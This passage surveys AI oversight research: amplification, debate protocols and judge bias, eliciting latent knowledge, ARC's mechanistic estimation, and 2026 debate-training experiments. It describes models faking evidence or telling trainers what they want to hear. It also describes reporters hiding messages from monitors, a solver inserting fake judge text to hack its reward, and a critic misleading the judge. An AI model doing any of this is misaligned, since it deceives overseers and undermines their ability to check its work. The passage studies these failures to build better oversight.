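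A misleading argument is harder to handle this way, because at some point someone has to decide whether the conclusion follows. Christiano suggests that people examine a description of their own reasoning, such as "I concluded that [x] followed from [a] and [b]", and ask whether it should have convinced them. Some bad arguments might remain convincing at every level of description, which would defeat the method. He finds it hard to construct a plausible example, and isn't sure on what grounds he would call such an argument bad.

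He also tried to work out when splitting a question makes it safer. Imagine a random process that produces questions. Half of the time, it makes up a question and then picks one of its subquestions at random. If µ(Q) is the probability that the process produces question Q, he defines the complexity of Q as

k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

so unusual questions are complex. With 16 subquestions per question, each subquestion has at least 1/32 of the combined probability of the questions that lead to it. "When did [a] happen?" can come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu. If 64 equally likely questions lead to it, it is at least twice as likely as any one of them, and therefore simpler. Repeated splitting should end in very simple questions. The group is safe if the simplest attack on a person is more complex than those. Christiano was sure that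 this wasn't the right definition of complexity and expected to find a better one.

People could test part of this directly. Ten people who each write a question every 30 seconds would produce about 2 million a year. Christiano guessed that if they tried to find attacks, they would succeed 10 to 1,000 times as often as by random sampling, which makes it feasible to check the equivalent of 100 million (10⁸) random questions. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ questions would contain no attack, but fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰.

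William Saunders, who wrote a guide to Christiano's approach, translated these numbers into text. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸ phrases of two words and 10²⁸ phrases of seven. He called this arrangement low-bandwidth oversight. In high-bandwidth oversight, a person has between 15 minutes and a day and can read as much of the input as time allows, but one corrupted person could corrupt others.

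A game inspired by Irving's work gave Christiano some evidence that tiny pieces can be enough. Two debaters argue about what an image shows. One might say it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then that two lines meeting at 60 degrees mark the edge of the left ear. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily, and that amplification could therefore classify images from similarly small pieces. But three informal rounds aren't enough to tell how well this works for other tasks.

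He later added a note to his proposal saying that meta-execution can't work on its own, though he still considered the basic approach to security plausible. Little work seems to have followed. A reader who searched the forum LessWrong years later found one passing mention of either term in the previous three years.

### What people lose with small pieces

Dividing the work into small pieces clearly harms translation. Someone who has learned French from many examples may be able to use that knowledge only by reading a whole sentence. Wei Dai proposed this example, and Christiano accepted the loss. He wrote that after enough rounds, the group might know no French and be able to suggest only looking in a dictionary. He hoped that a large enough group of people limited to the billion most common questions could still learn whatever else they needed from outside sources.

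In the 2018 post *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai applied the example to safety. Amplification relies on people being corrigible, which roughly means that they try to help the user and keep the user in control. To do this, a person forms a picture of the user, works out what a request means and balances the user's wishes against their values. People can't fully explain how they do this. Someone who sees only a few words at a time would interpret requests too literally and might not notice that a sentence has two meanings. Showing them longer passages would restore this understanding but make attacks possible again. Dai saw the same dilemma in learning from outside experts, since a large question could corrupt the expert and a small one would miss what the expert knows.

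In the discussion under the post, Dai gave the example of an AI system that secretly hacks a bank after its user asks for money, because it doesn't know the user would object. Christiano regarded this as incompetence and thought a competent system could probably avoid it. He would call the system incorrigible if it hid the hacking to keep the user from stopping it. Saunders similarly distinguished competence from intentions. He thought that people who see a lot might be capable but go wrong in their intentions, while people who see very little might mean well but lack competence. He didn't know whether any amount in between would give enough of both.

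Saunders suggested that AI researchers could spend a long time preparing people for the limited set of questions. Dai replied that such people would be "human transistors" carrying out a fixed procedure, which developers could just as well program into a computer. Christiano answered that the procedure might be far too slow to run directly, and that amplification could make it practical. He also thought people who see small inputs can still express much more than a hand-written program. He conceded that a small core of questions would not be enough to detect ambiguities reliably, but hoped this ability would grow with amplification.

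Christiano called the post a "reasonable but not decisive objection" to his best guess about how amplification could work. Saunders became more nervous about the approach. He pointed out that with a finite set of questions, developers could replace the person with a table of answers, so anyone who doubts that many such tables could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could.

Splitting a task into small pieces also doesn't stop well-behaved people from jointly producing a harmful plan. Suppose one person asks what the user wants and receives an approximate description, and another asks which behaviour is best according to that description. The answer may include preventing the user from correcting the description. Christiano recommends asking instead what to do given that the description is only the best guess about the user's values. People would need to learn such rules,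 because each step of the harmful plan looks sensible.

### A judge who prefers good news

In prover-estimator debate, a human judge settles the last subclaim. Charlie Steiner, a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, asked what would happen if the judge always found claims with a positive tone probable and claims with a negative tone improbable. Alice, the prover, writes the subclaims and picks the one the judge will see. Bob, the estimator, loses if his probabilities contradict each other or the judge. Steiner thought Alice could force the judge to give inconsistent answers, so that Bob would lose either way.

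Suppose Alice claims a bridge design is safe, which is true if the cables and the towers are both sound. She can word the subclaims cheerfully ("the cables have ample strength") or grimly ("the cables will not snap and drown the passengers"). The judge accepts every cheerful subclaim and rejects every grim one. Bob must give his probability for the main claim first, so Alice can choose the wording that contradicts it. The table uses the same stakes as the earlier one-round examples, and Bob gives each subclaim the answer he expects from the judge.

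| Bob's probability that the design is safe | Alice's wording | Initial reward | Consistency check | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Cheerful | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | Either | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 100% | Grim | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Disagreeing with the judge doesn't help Bob, because he loses at least as much in the human check as he saves in the consistency check. Alice can therefore count on at least 0.375 whether or not the bridge is safe. With a reliable judge and a truthful Bob, she would get 0.25 for an honest answer.

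Irving replied that debate is a quick way to evaluate a very large computation, in which people would examine every branch instead of one. Debate is then safe only if the full computation is safe, even with small disturbances, and training on debate produces something close to it. A biased judge can make the full computation unsafe, even if training approximates it well. In the bridge example, people who examined all of Alice's cheerful subclaims would accept them all and approve an unsafe bridge.

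The distinction identifies the source of the error, but it doesn't protect Bob. Irving agreed this is a big issue and said some of the work might move from the full computation to the protocol. He was particularly concerned about plans to use scalable oversight for automated safety research, because people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues likewise warn that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in scalable oversight.

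### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, looks for debate rules that tolerate some of these errors. He starts with a procedure that would be safe if people made no mistakes, or perhaps only random ones. Asking enough people can correct for random mistakes, but when people share an error, the procedure has to ask different questions. We may not know which questions to avoid, so he assumes only that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ.

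His rule lets Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, overwrite the judge's answers to any questions he chooses, up to a fraction ε of the distribution. Suppose there are 100,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may overwrite 1,000 answers. If the judge is wrong on at most 1,000 questions, Bob can correct every mistake, and a false claim that depended on them fails. But Bob can also overwrite correct answers, so Alice loses if her true claim rests on a single question. She wins if it needs only a majority of 3,001 questions, since Bob would have to change 1,501 answers. If both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any set of questions making up at most ε of the distribution.

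The rule tolerates any pattern of errors within the limit, including shared ones. It doesn't cover Steiner's judge, whose bias affects every claim with a positive or negative tone and so probably far more than 1% of questions. Irving hopes people can deal with errors by other means when they know where they are.

The choice of distribution creates another gap in the assumption. A judge might be wrong on only 1% of the questions people normally receive, while trained debaters steer almost every debate into that 1%. The judge would then nearly always be wrong, even though the assumption still held. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI agents do alignment research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that shared weights and training data may make their outputs more correlated than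 those of human researchers. The paper's forum version adds that existing protocols such as debate may not work for this purpose because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

Developers could instead measure errors on the questions that trained debaters bring to the judge. They can learn the distribution of these questions from the debaters' behaviour, but they would still have to assume that the judge is wrong on only a fraction ε of it.

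### Overruling through a saved copy

Bob can't write down his choice for every possible question, so Irving uses saved copies, as in cross-examination. After the main question is known, the organisers save a copy of Bob, called Cliff. They can ask Cliff whether to reject the judge's answer to any question, and they reset him each time so that he can't adapt to the debate. They test him on questions drawn from μ. If Cliff rejected 5% of answers instead of the permitted 1%, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 50 rejections instead of 10. In the debate that follows, Bob can set the answer wherever Cliff rejects the judge's.

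This version tolerates errors that Cliff can recognise from the start, if they stay within the allowance. It fails if the important errors become apparent only after Alice has developed her argument. Irving considered building up Cliff's choices during the debate, but didn't know how to divide the allowance between branches that may ask the same questions. If computing power is limited, the protection is narrower still, because Bob can overwrite only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently.

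Wei Dai described a case in which the rule would stop an honest Alice from winning. He replaced the human judge with an oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually halt. Alice and Bob debate whether one program, T, halts, and μ makes all programs equally likely. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit programs, so a 1% allowance lets Bob overwrite the answers for about 11 billion of them. He can include T and every program whose behaviour would give the judge information about T. Alice then loses unless she can prove the answer herself, even though the oracle made no mistakes. Dai asked whether Bob chooses after seeing the question. In the version with Cliff he does, because the organisers save the copy after the debate's question is known.

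Dai also asked how anyone could determine ε by experiment, since many questions have no known correct answers to compare with the judge's. Irving suggested giving larger teams of experts more time on some questions and measuring how often the ordinary judge disagrees with them, though this requires knowing μ. Another reader, Roger Dearnaley, thought a single number was too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired or rushed, and these may be mostly random, while manipulation can push everyone in the same direction.

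Irving's other suggestion was to raise ε until debate stops making progress on the intended tasks, then lower it slightly. He admitted this "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate at which debate remains useful, but the judge's actual error rate may be higher.

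## Knowledge that no argument conveys: from amplification to eliciting latent knowledge

Even a judge who never makes a mistake can rule only on what debaters or assistants can explain. Christiano (2020), in *Inaccessible Information*, argues that AI systems may well learn important facts that nobody can get them to explain. His example is a model that predicts what Alice will say next. Its developers can check each prediction by waiting for her to speak. To predict well, the model may have built a detailed picture of her thoughts, but nobody can check an answer to "What is Alice thinking?", so training can't reward the correct one. Over the next two years, Christiano and several colleagues looked for a protocol that would get models to report such facts, and found a counterexample to each protocol they tried.

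### Facts that nobody can check

Christiano calls information accessible if people can check it using other accessible information, or if a model that learns to answer checkable questions also answers questions about it correctly. For example, a model trained to predict the next day might also predict the next month correctly. Christiano wasn't sure how often models generalize this way. He thought a model of Alice was unlikely to start describing her thoughts, because it would need extra machinery to turn its internal representation into words.

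Human intuition is similar. Someone who feels that a tower of cards will fall, or that a piece of code will be hard to maintain, may have no justification except that such feelings have usually been right. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a hypothetical world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People there could train a model on a few hundred days of observations and use it to predict the planets' positions accurately many days ahead, without ever hearing of gravity.

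One example is the translation problem that critics of amplification raised early on, in which each helper knows only one of the two languages. Suppose a model has learned French and English from millions of paired sentences. One helper can judge whether the English sounds natural and another whether the French does, but neither can tell whether the two sentences mean the same thing. Splitting the question up doesn't help, because no helper at the bottom of the tree knows how the two languages correspond either. In a debate, one side could claim that a French phrase means "to give up" and the other that it means "to fall asleep". A judge who speaks only English could ask for examples from the training data, but the model's choice may depend on faint patterns in thousands of sentences.

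In *My research methodology*, Christiano turns the problem into a failure story for amplification and debate. A model is trained on a large number of videos by gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts it in many small steps until it has a picture of the physical world that predicts the videos well. This search takes far more computation than the trained model can do when it answers a question, and it produces too many intermediate results for the model to store. An assistant therefore can't retrace the search, and a debater can't break it down into claims for a judge. Nobody can write out the argument in this case, whereas an obfuscated argument can be written out and has an error somewhere in it.

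The model's picture of the world includes events that no camera records, such as what code a computer is running. Developers who don't trust it fall behind competitors who do, but relying on it may lead them to approve a plan in which a computer out of view takes over the cameras. To show how much a decision-maker can lose by relying only on checkable facts, Christiano describes a company that decides everything by testing short-term metrics. Its code becomes impossible to maintain, it loses its customers' goodwill, and it can no longer hire anyone.

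A model trained to give plausible and consistent answers about Alice's thoughts can do so without reporting its picture of her. It can instead give whichever answers would please its trainers. Wherever the trainers can check, the pleasing answer is the true one, so this policy does at least as well in training as honesty. It may also be simpler, because it doesn't need the machinery for putting the picture into words. Christiano concluded that amplification and debate probably can't solve the whole problem on their own, though he still considered amplification the best concrete method to develop further.

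### Searching for a model that people can use

Christiano's repair, imitative generalisation, looks for a description of the data that people can understand and use. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, explains a simplified version with pictures of dogs. Every husky in the labelled pictures stands on snow, but some huskies in the unlabelled pictures stand on grass. An ordinary neural network may learn that a picture with a white lower half shows a husky, and then mislabel the huskies on grass. A person would find this rule absurd and prefer the rule that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.

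The method uses this preference in four steps:

1. Train one model to predict how plausible people would find any set of instructions z, and another to predict how likely they would think each label is if they followed z.
2. Search for the instructions with the highest score, log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z), where xᵢ is a labelled picture and yᵢ is its label.
3. Give those instructions to people, who use them to label some of the new pictures.
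4. Train a model to imitate these people, and let it label the rest.

Suppose people would give the rule about wolf-like dogs a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and the rule about white pixels 1 in 10 million. Both rules give each of the 100 training labels a probability of 99%, so the labels alone cannot separate them. With natural logarithms, the first rule scores −7.9 and the second −17.1, so the search picks the first.

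The models only imitate people on the kinds of questions they were trained on. People follow the instructions to generalise from snow to grass, so the result doesn't depend on how a neural network generalises. In the camera example, z would be a description of the world that lets people predict the video. If they understood it, they could also work out whether someone had tampered with the camera.

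Barnes calls this more of a research proposal than an algorithm, mainly because nobody knows what form z should take. Text could become far too long to read, although amplification or debate might help people find the relevant parts. Text is also hard to search through, and may be a poor way to convey what a model has learned about, say, protein folding. The alternative is a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". Even a blind person could use such a network to label pictures without going through them pixel by pixel. However, the notes might describe a snow detector as a husky detector and still fit the training labels just as well. People would have to notice that the supposed husky detector responds without any sign of ears, a tail or fur, and give those notes a low prior probability.

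### A model made only of atoms

Christiano's counterexample to this method is a z that describes the world purely in terms of atoms. It predicts what people will do by simulating their atoms. To predict the video, it reads the bits directly from the simulated computer that stores the file.

To tell whether someone has hacked the camera, people would also need to know which arrangements of atoms are cameras and which are hackers. But each statement of this kind might be false, so adding it to z lowers z's prior probability, and it doesn't help predict the pixels. If people give one such statement a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, adding it lowers the score by 6.9. The search therefore leaves these statements out.

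Christiano found a contradiction in this story, because the computer that runs the simulation would also have to simulate itself. He could, as he puts it, breathe a temporary sigh of relief.

Christiano then asked whether the story needed such a detailed simulation. Any real model has to treat some parts of the world in a rough, high-level way, but it could use concepts that are more basic than people's, or just unfamiliar and simpler. Statements that connect those concepts with cameras and hackers would still lower the prior without improving the predictions. The contradiction had therefore ruled out a detail of the story but not the reason for the failure. Christiano decided that the new version could probably happen, and went back to improving or replacing imitative generalisation. He acknowledges that the story is exotic, and includes it partly to show how broadly he is willing to use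 the word "plausible".

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), asks how to train a model to report what it already knows. It describes a vault full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. As in Christiano's camera example, an AI system chooses its actions by how good the predicted video looks to people, so it too may pick a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera.

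To predict the misleading picture correctly, the predictor must in some sense have worked out that the tampering would happen. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the reporter answers honestly, people can reject the plan without understanding how the trick works.

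"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" supposes that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are diagrams of variables with arrows showing how the probability of each depends on others. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person has one for where the diamond is. An honest reporter, called the direct translator, looks through the points, finds the diamond and says where it is. Another possible reporter, the human simulator, works out from the predicted video what a person who watched it would believe.

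| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

The obvious way to train a reporter is to use only cases where people are sure of the answer, like the first two rows. Both reporters then get a perfect score, so the data doesn't determine which one training will produce. If people mislabel even a few cases, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

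### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues turn the cycle of proposals and failure stories into a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes how the predictor might work and how people might reason. The builder says which reporter should result in that case, and the breaker tries to describe a bad reporter that training might produce instead.

To win, the breaker has to show that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows better. A thief quickly replacing the diamond with a fake is a clear case, but replacing its carbon atoms one at a time over many years is not, because people may disagree about whether the diamond is still there. It was hard to agree on who had won a round with Christiano's more general failure stories, and this restriction makes it easier.

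After training on easy cases fails, the builder lets a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers and then label what really happened. Suppose a person could think of 100 software vulnerabilities in the camera. The operator uses number 9, while the observers check only 12, 17 and 90 and conclude that nobody has tampered with anything. A reporter that simulates the observers now gives wrong answers in training. But the breaker can describe a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100. It would match the honest reporter in training but still miss an attack that exploits a property of transistors that no person understands.

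The builder's next strategy is to have AI assistants improve people's understanding, including of transistors. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that debate, amplification or a similar protocol works as intended, so the assistants honestly describe whatever they find out. The breaker replies that the predictor learned through gradient descent, while the assistants have to use something like science, with hypotheses, experiments and arguments that people can follow. These two ways of learning may differ greatly in cost. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold might be much cheaper to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. If the assistants cost too much, developers can't use them to teach people everything the predictor knows. Training may then produce a reporter that simulates people who are as well informed as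 the budget allows.

This counterexample would remain even if someone fixed every problem with dishonest debaters. But it depends on a claim about how much computation learning requires, which nobody has established. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a builder could defeat the counterexample by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can, without much more computation. They also describe a more optimistic view on which debate is enough for now. Developers would use it to train only weaker systems, which could then help solve the problem for stronger ones.

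Imitative generalisation might avoid the difference in efficiency by searching for the best model of the world that people could adopt. The breaker answers that the best model may have no variable for "diamond", as in the rebuilt physics story. People could use it to predict the video, but not to say what happened in the room. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code of our universe from the aliens who simulate it. People might recognise familiar objects in the running program much sooner than they could have written it, but the builder still has to describe how they would know they had matched the objects correctly. The Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the vault report, describes this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

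### Making dishonesty more expensive

The builder can also keep the training data unchanged and penalise reporters for how they compute their answers. Each penalty in the table targets something that the human simulator seems to need and the direct translator doesn't.

| What the builder penalises | Why it might favour honesty | The breaker's counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator has to contain a person's whole picture of the world | If the predictor is very large, translating its concepts can take an even longer program |
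| Computing time | The simulator has to reason as a person would, while the translator can look up the answer | If the human reasoning needed in training is easy, simulating it can be quicker than searching a huge predictor |
| Working with many different predictors | The simulator needs only the video, so it works with almost any predictor | The simulator can check for the expected predictor and talk nonsense if it finds another |

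Another penalty targets reporters that rely on results the predictor computes late. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor works out that the diamond is gone, but the simulator seems to need the finished video. The breaker imagines a robber who first makes the camera show a safe diamond forever, and will steal the real one only if nobody can notice. Once the camera has been tampered with, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the theft is still undecided. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is will finish early, and will be wrong if the robber steals the diamond.

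The builder can also compare answers across many situations. If the reporter mentions tampering whenever it is visible but never in nearly identical cases where it is hidden, people have reason to be suspicious. Christiano and colleagues relate this to protocols in which a judge can cross-examine several provers effectively because they can't communicate. If the reporter has no information about which other situations people will ask about, honest answers might be the easiest for it to produce. The breaker replies that the reporter could learn to produce whatever looks consistent to people, and that this is perhaps easier than translation. Christiano and colleagues consider this argument far from conclusive, and think there may be a consistency check that gives honesty a large advantage.

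They ended with several penalties that made dishonesty harder, but none worked in every case. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

### The 2022 prize contest

In January and February 2022, ARC invited others to play the builder. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for each winning strategy. An entry had to handle every counterexample listed so far, so that the breaker would need a new one, but it didn't have to solve the problem.

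The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals. ARC gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. It was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, and by how similar they were. Most of them explored approaches ARC had already considered.

Some entries rewarded reporters for answers that vary with the predictor's internal state, because the direct translator tells a safe diamond from a faked picture of one, while the simulator gives the same answer for both. But a dishonest reporter can use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video. Its answers then vary enough to earn the reward but are unrelated to whether the diamond is safe.

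The most common winning idea was to reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI system with a task such as guessing what the predictor is computing. The reporter can cheat by hiding messages in its choice of words. Limiting it to short answers prevents this, but it can still encode messages in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Even if people ask only relevant questions, the reporter may still be free to choose its answer about whether someone has tampered with the camera.

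Sam Marks proposed penalising large changes in the reporter's answer when the predictor's internal state changes only slightly. Suppose a thief puts up a screen with a fake picture, taking one second on the first attempt and half as long on each later one. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The honest answer hardly changes from the ninth attempt, but the simulator's switches suddenly from "stolen" to "safe". The counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely alters a sentence but greatly changes what it describes, so the honest reporter would incur the penalty too.

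Barnes and Nate Thomas were among those who won prizes for proposing to train a sequence of reporters. They would start with a predictor so simple that answering honestly is the easiest policy for the reporter to learn, then strengthen the predictor gradually and adapt the reporter at each step. ARC notes that many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest. The breaker supposes that the predictor at some point adds a completely different way of predicting, which at first has very little influence on the result. The honest reporter then needs a whole new translation for the new part, and adding a human simulator for it may be easier.

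Another group of entries proposed recognising the simulator by its resemblance to programs known to predict human behaviour. A reporter could defeat this test by obfuscating its workings, scrambling them so thoroughly that nobody can adapt them for another purpose.

Many entrants proposed using AI assistants or debates to produce better training data. ARC replied that the human simulator already represents the end result of such a process, in which each AI helps people train the next. To make progress, a builder would have to show that simulating this process is too slow or complicated, or that the process answers every question correctly.

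Most of these counterexamples assume that predicting what people will believe can be much simpler and faster than translating what the predictor knows. This may be true of only some AI systems. That possibility is enough to defeat a proposal in the builder's game, but the contest provides no evidence about how often a real reporter would be dishonest.

### Estimating failure without a reporter

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved towards predicting how a model behaves by analysing its internal computation. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, describes the plan. ARC hopes to monitor a model as it trains, record the structure that forms in it, and use this to estimate quantities such as the probability of a catastrophic failure. Developers would then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. They wouldn't need to wait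 for a catastrophic failure in testing, which might never happen if the model behaved well whenever it was tested.

The estimates must be mechanistic, a term that ARC hasn't fully defined. The basic rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. For example, suppose we want to estimate the average, over the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, of a function that is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. Checking 1,000 of these numbers might give 520 values of +1 and 480 of −1, which add up to 40. Ordinary sampling assumes that the other numbers are similar, so it gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate starts by presuming that the two values are equally common and unrelated from one number to the next. The 1,000 checks are then no evidence about the other numbers, whose values are expected to cancel out, so the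 estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. This could be badly wrong if there is an unknown pattern. ARC hopes that whenever such an estimate fails, someone can explain the pattern and add it to the calculation.

Much of the current work concerns average cases. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that for any type of model and any desired precision, some mechanistic method does at least as well as sampling, on average over randomly chosen models of that type. For one simple kind of neural network, ARC has a method that estimates the average output with less computation than sampling needs. It starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates statistics of each layer from those of the layer before. The error only has to be small on average over random weights, so the method may still give poor estimates for a few networks.

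A trained network is not random, and one that had learned to deceive people would be among the unusual cases, so ARC has kept its worst-case goal. It hopes to describe the structure that training creates well enough to treat the network as a typical member of some other, narrower group, and then apply an average-case method to that group. Obfuscation is an obstacle here too, because most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a program so that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network were scrambled this way, no analysis of the finished network could find the structure, so ARC wants to watch the structure form during training.

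According to the researcher, ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into a better estimate, and continued failure to find one would be a huge red flag. Another project, mechanistic anomaly detection, is mostly on hold. It would flag outputs that look good for the wrong reasons, as when the camera shows a diamond because someone has tampered with it. Nobody has yet turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

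The plan also needs a precise rule for scoring what a model does. The rule must distinguish making the world better from making the user think it is better, much as an honest reporter must distinguish a safe diamond from one that only looks safe. The researcher considers this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda and doesn't expect anyone to be able to test methods for years.

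## Counterexamples found by training debaters

Researchers usually find counterexamples to debate by thinking about its rules, but training debaters can also uncover them, because training reinforces any strategy that wins, including ones nobody had in mind. In 2026, several groups trained or optimised language models on debate games. Some of the debaters learned to win without being right, mostly by exploiting the judge. No group reported a debater that won with an obfuscated argument, but their experiments could not have detected one.

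### Prover-estimator debate with small models

Guan and Hou trained prover-estimator debate with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. They trained separate copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, as prover and estimator. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test whose passages are often several thousand words long. The prover had to break down the claim that a particular answer was correct. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the person who judges the last subclaim.

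The estimator learned after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth, following the theoretical recommendation that the estimator adapt faster. The estimator's penalty was the Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the claim's truth value (1 or 0). A probability of 90% gives a penalty of 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false, while 50% always gives 0.25. The prover received more reward for choosing subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct final answers.

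Neither player learned much in up to 100 rounds. The estimator's Brier score kept fluctuating, and its accuracy stayed near 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour stayed close to the original model's. Guan and Hou expect that an untrained prover would have done about as well. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The estimator answered close to 50% at every level, although it could read the passage.

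The prover hardly changes, so the measurements show a failure to learn, not a new trick. The abstract describes agents that "converge to degenerate strategies", but this prover hasn't converged on any strategy.

These results also don't contradict the prover-estimator theorem, which concerns equilibria in which the prover knows the answers to her subclaims and has stable arguments. The models reached no such equilibrium, and the prover could rarely produce a relevant subclaim. In the theorem, the estimator also loses whatever the prover gains, whereas here the estimator learned directly from the correct labels. Guan and Hou agree that their results don't refute the protocol, but they call the failures structural rather than a matter of scale. That is hard to establish with small models and shallow debates, both of which they list as limitations. The experiment is evidence against the hope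 that standard training will find the honest equilibrium when a developer applies the theory's incentives to an ordinary model.

### Better answers from a misled judge

Most of the other experiments used a simpler game in which the debaters don't split claims into subclaims. One model proposes a solution, another criticises it, and a judge who reads the whole exchange decides whether the solution is correct.

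A July 2026 experiment trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, to play both proposer and critic on problems from MATH, a standard set of competition questions. It used a weaker model as judge and compared debate with a proposer without a critic and a proposer rewarded from the answer key. The proposer's answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. This is judge hacking, or winning by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of by being right. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) discusses the experiment as concurrent work.

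A game can fail completeness and still train a better proposer, because the reward only has to favour correct answers on average. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, but accepts only 30% and 5% after the critic learns to bluff. Completeness now fails because an honest proposer usually loses, yet the proposer's average reward is still six times as high for a correct solution as for a wrong one.

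Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems before training. They suspect the experimenters therefore held it back by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words).

Earlier training experiments had measured the judge's accuracy instead of the proposer's. Anthropic (2023) described a design in which debaters and judge train together on questions with known answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported that debate training raised judge accuracy by four percentage points. It found no such gain for consultancy, in which a model learns to persuade a judge without an opponent. But the experimenters assigned the debaters their sides, and the assigned side was wrong half the time, so the study could not show whether debate improves the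 answers a model chooses for itself.

### Reward hacking in mathematics

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as both Alice, who solves a problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solves about 67% of the problems on its own and did not change during training. It voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

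| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who reads only Alice's solution | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge who also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% | Stays about level |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Stays about level |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the lone solver and the answer key. The gain is only two points, and Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy held up afterwards. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't know when to stop training.

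Without Bob, Alice learned to hack the judge by including text in her solutions that posed as the judge's or critic's words. About 90% of her solutions did this when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. Her rewards rose as her accuracy fell. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob in the game, Alice did not develop these habits, and the judge's verdicts kept matching the answer key for much longer.

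This result depends on a limit of 50 to 150 words on Bob's critiques. In early runs without it, Bob wrote at length and won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post with the same title as the paper, add that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. The paper concludes that judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. However, the word limit may not leave a critic enough room to explain a subtle error.

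Even under the limit, Bob was not an honest critic. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he was rewarded only when Alice lost, and by late in training he rarely conceded. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems. OpenAI's human debaters had similar disputes in 2019 and 2020, so they appointed someone to settle what a question meant.

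Brown-Cohen and Kenton find it acceptable for Bob to lie as long as Alice's answers improve, because developers would keep only her first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare him to a defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They are less comfortable with his attempts to sway the judge through emphasis and capital letters.

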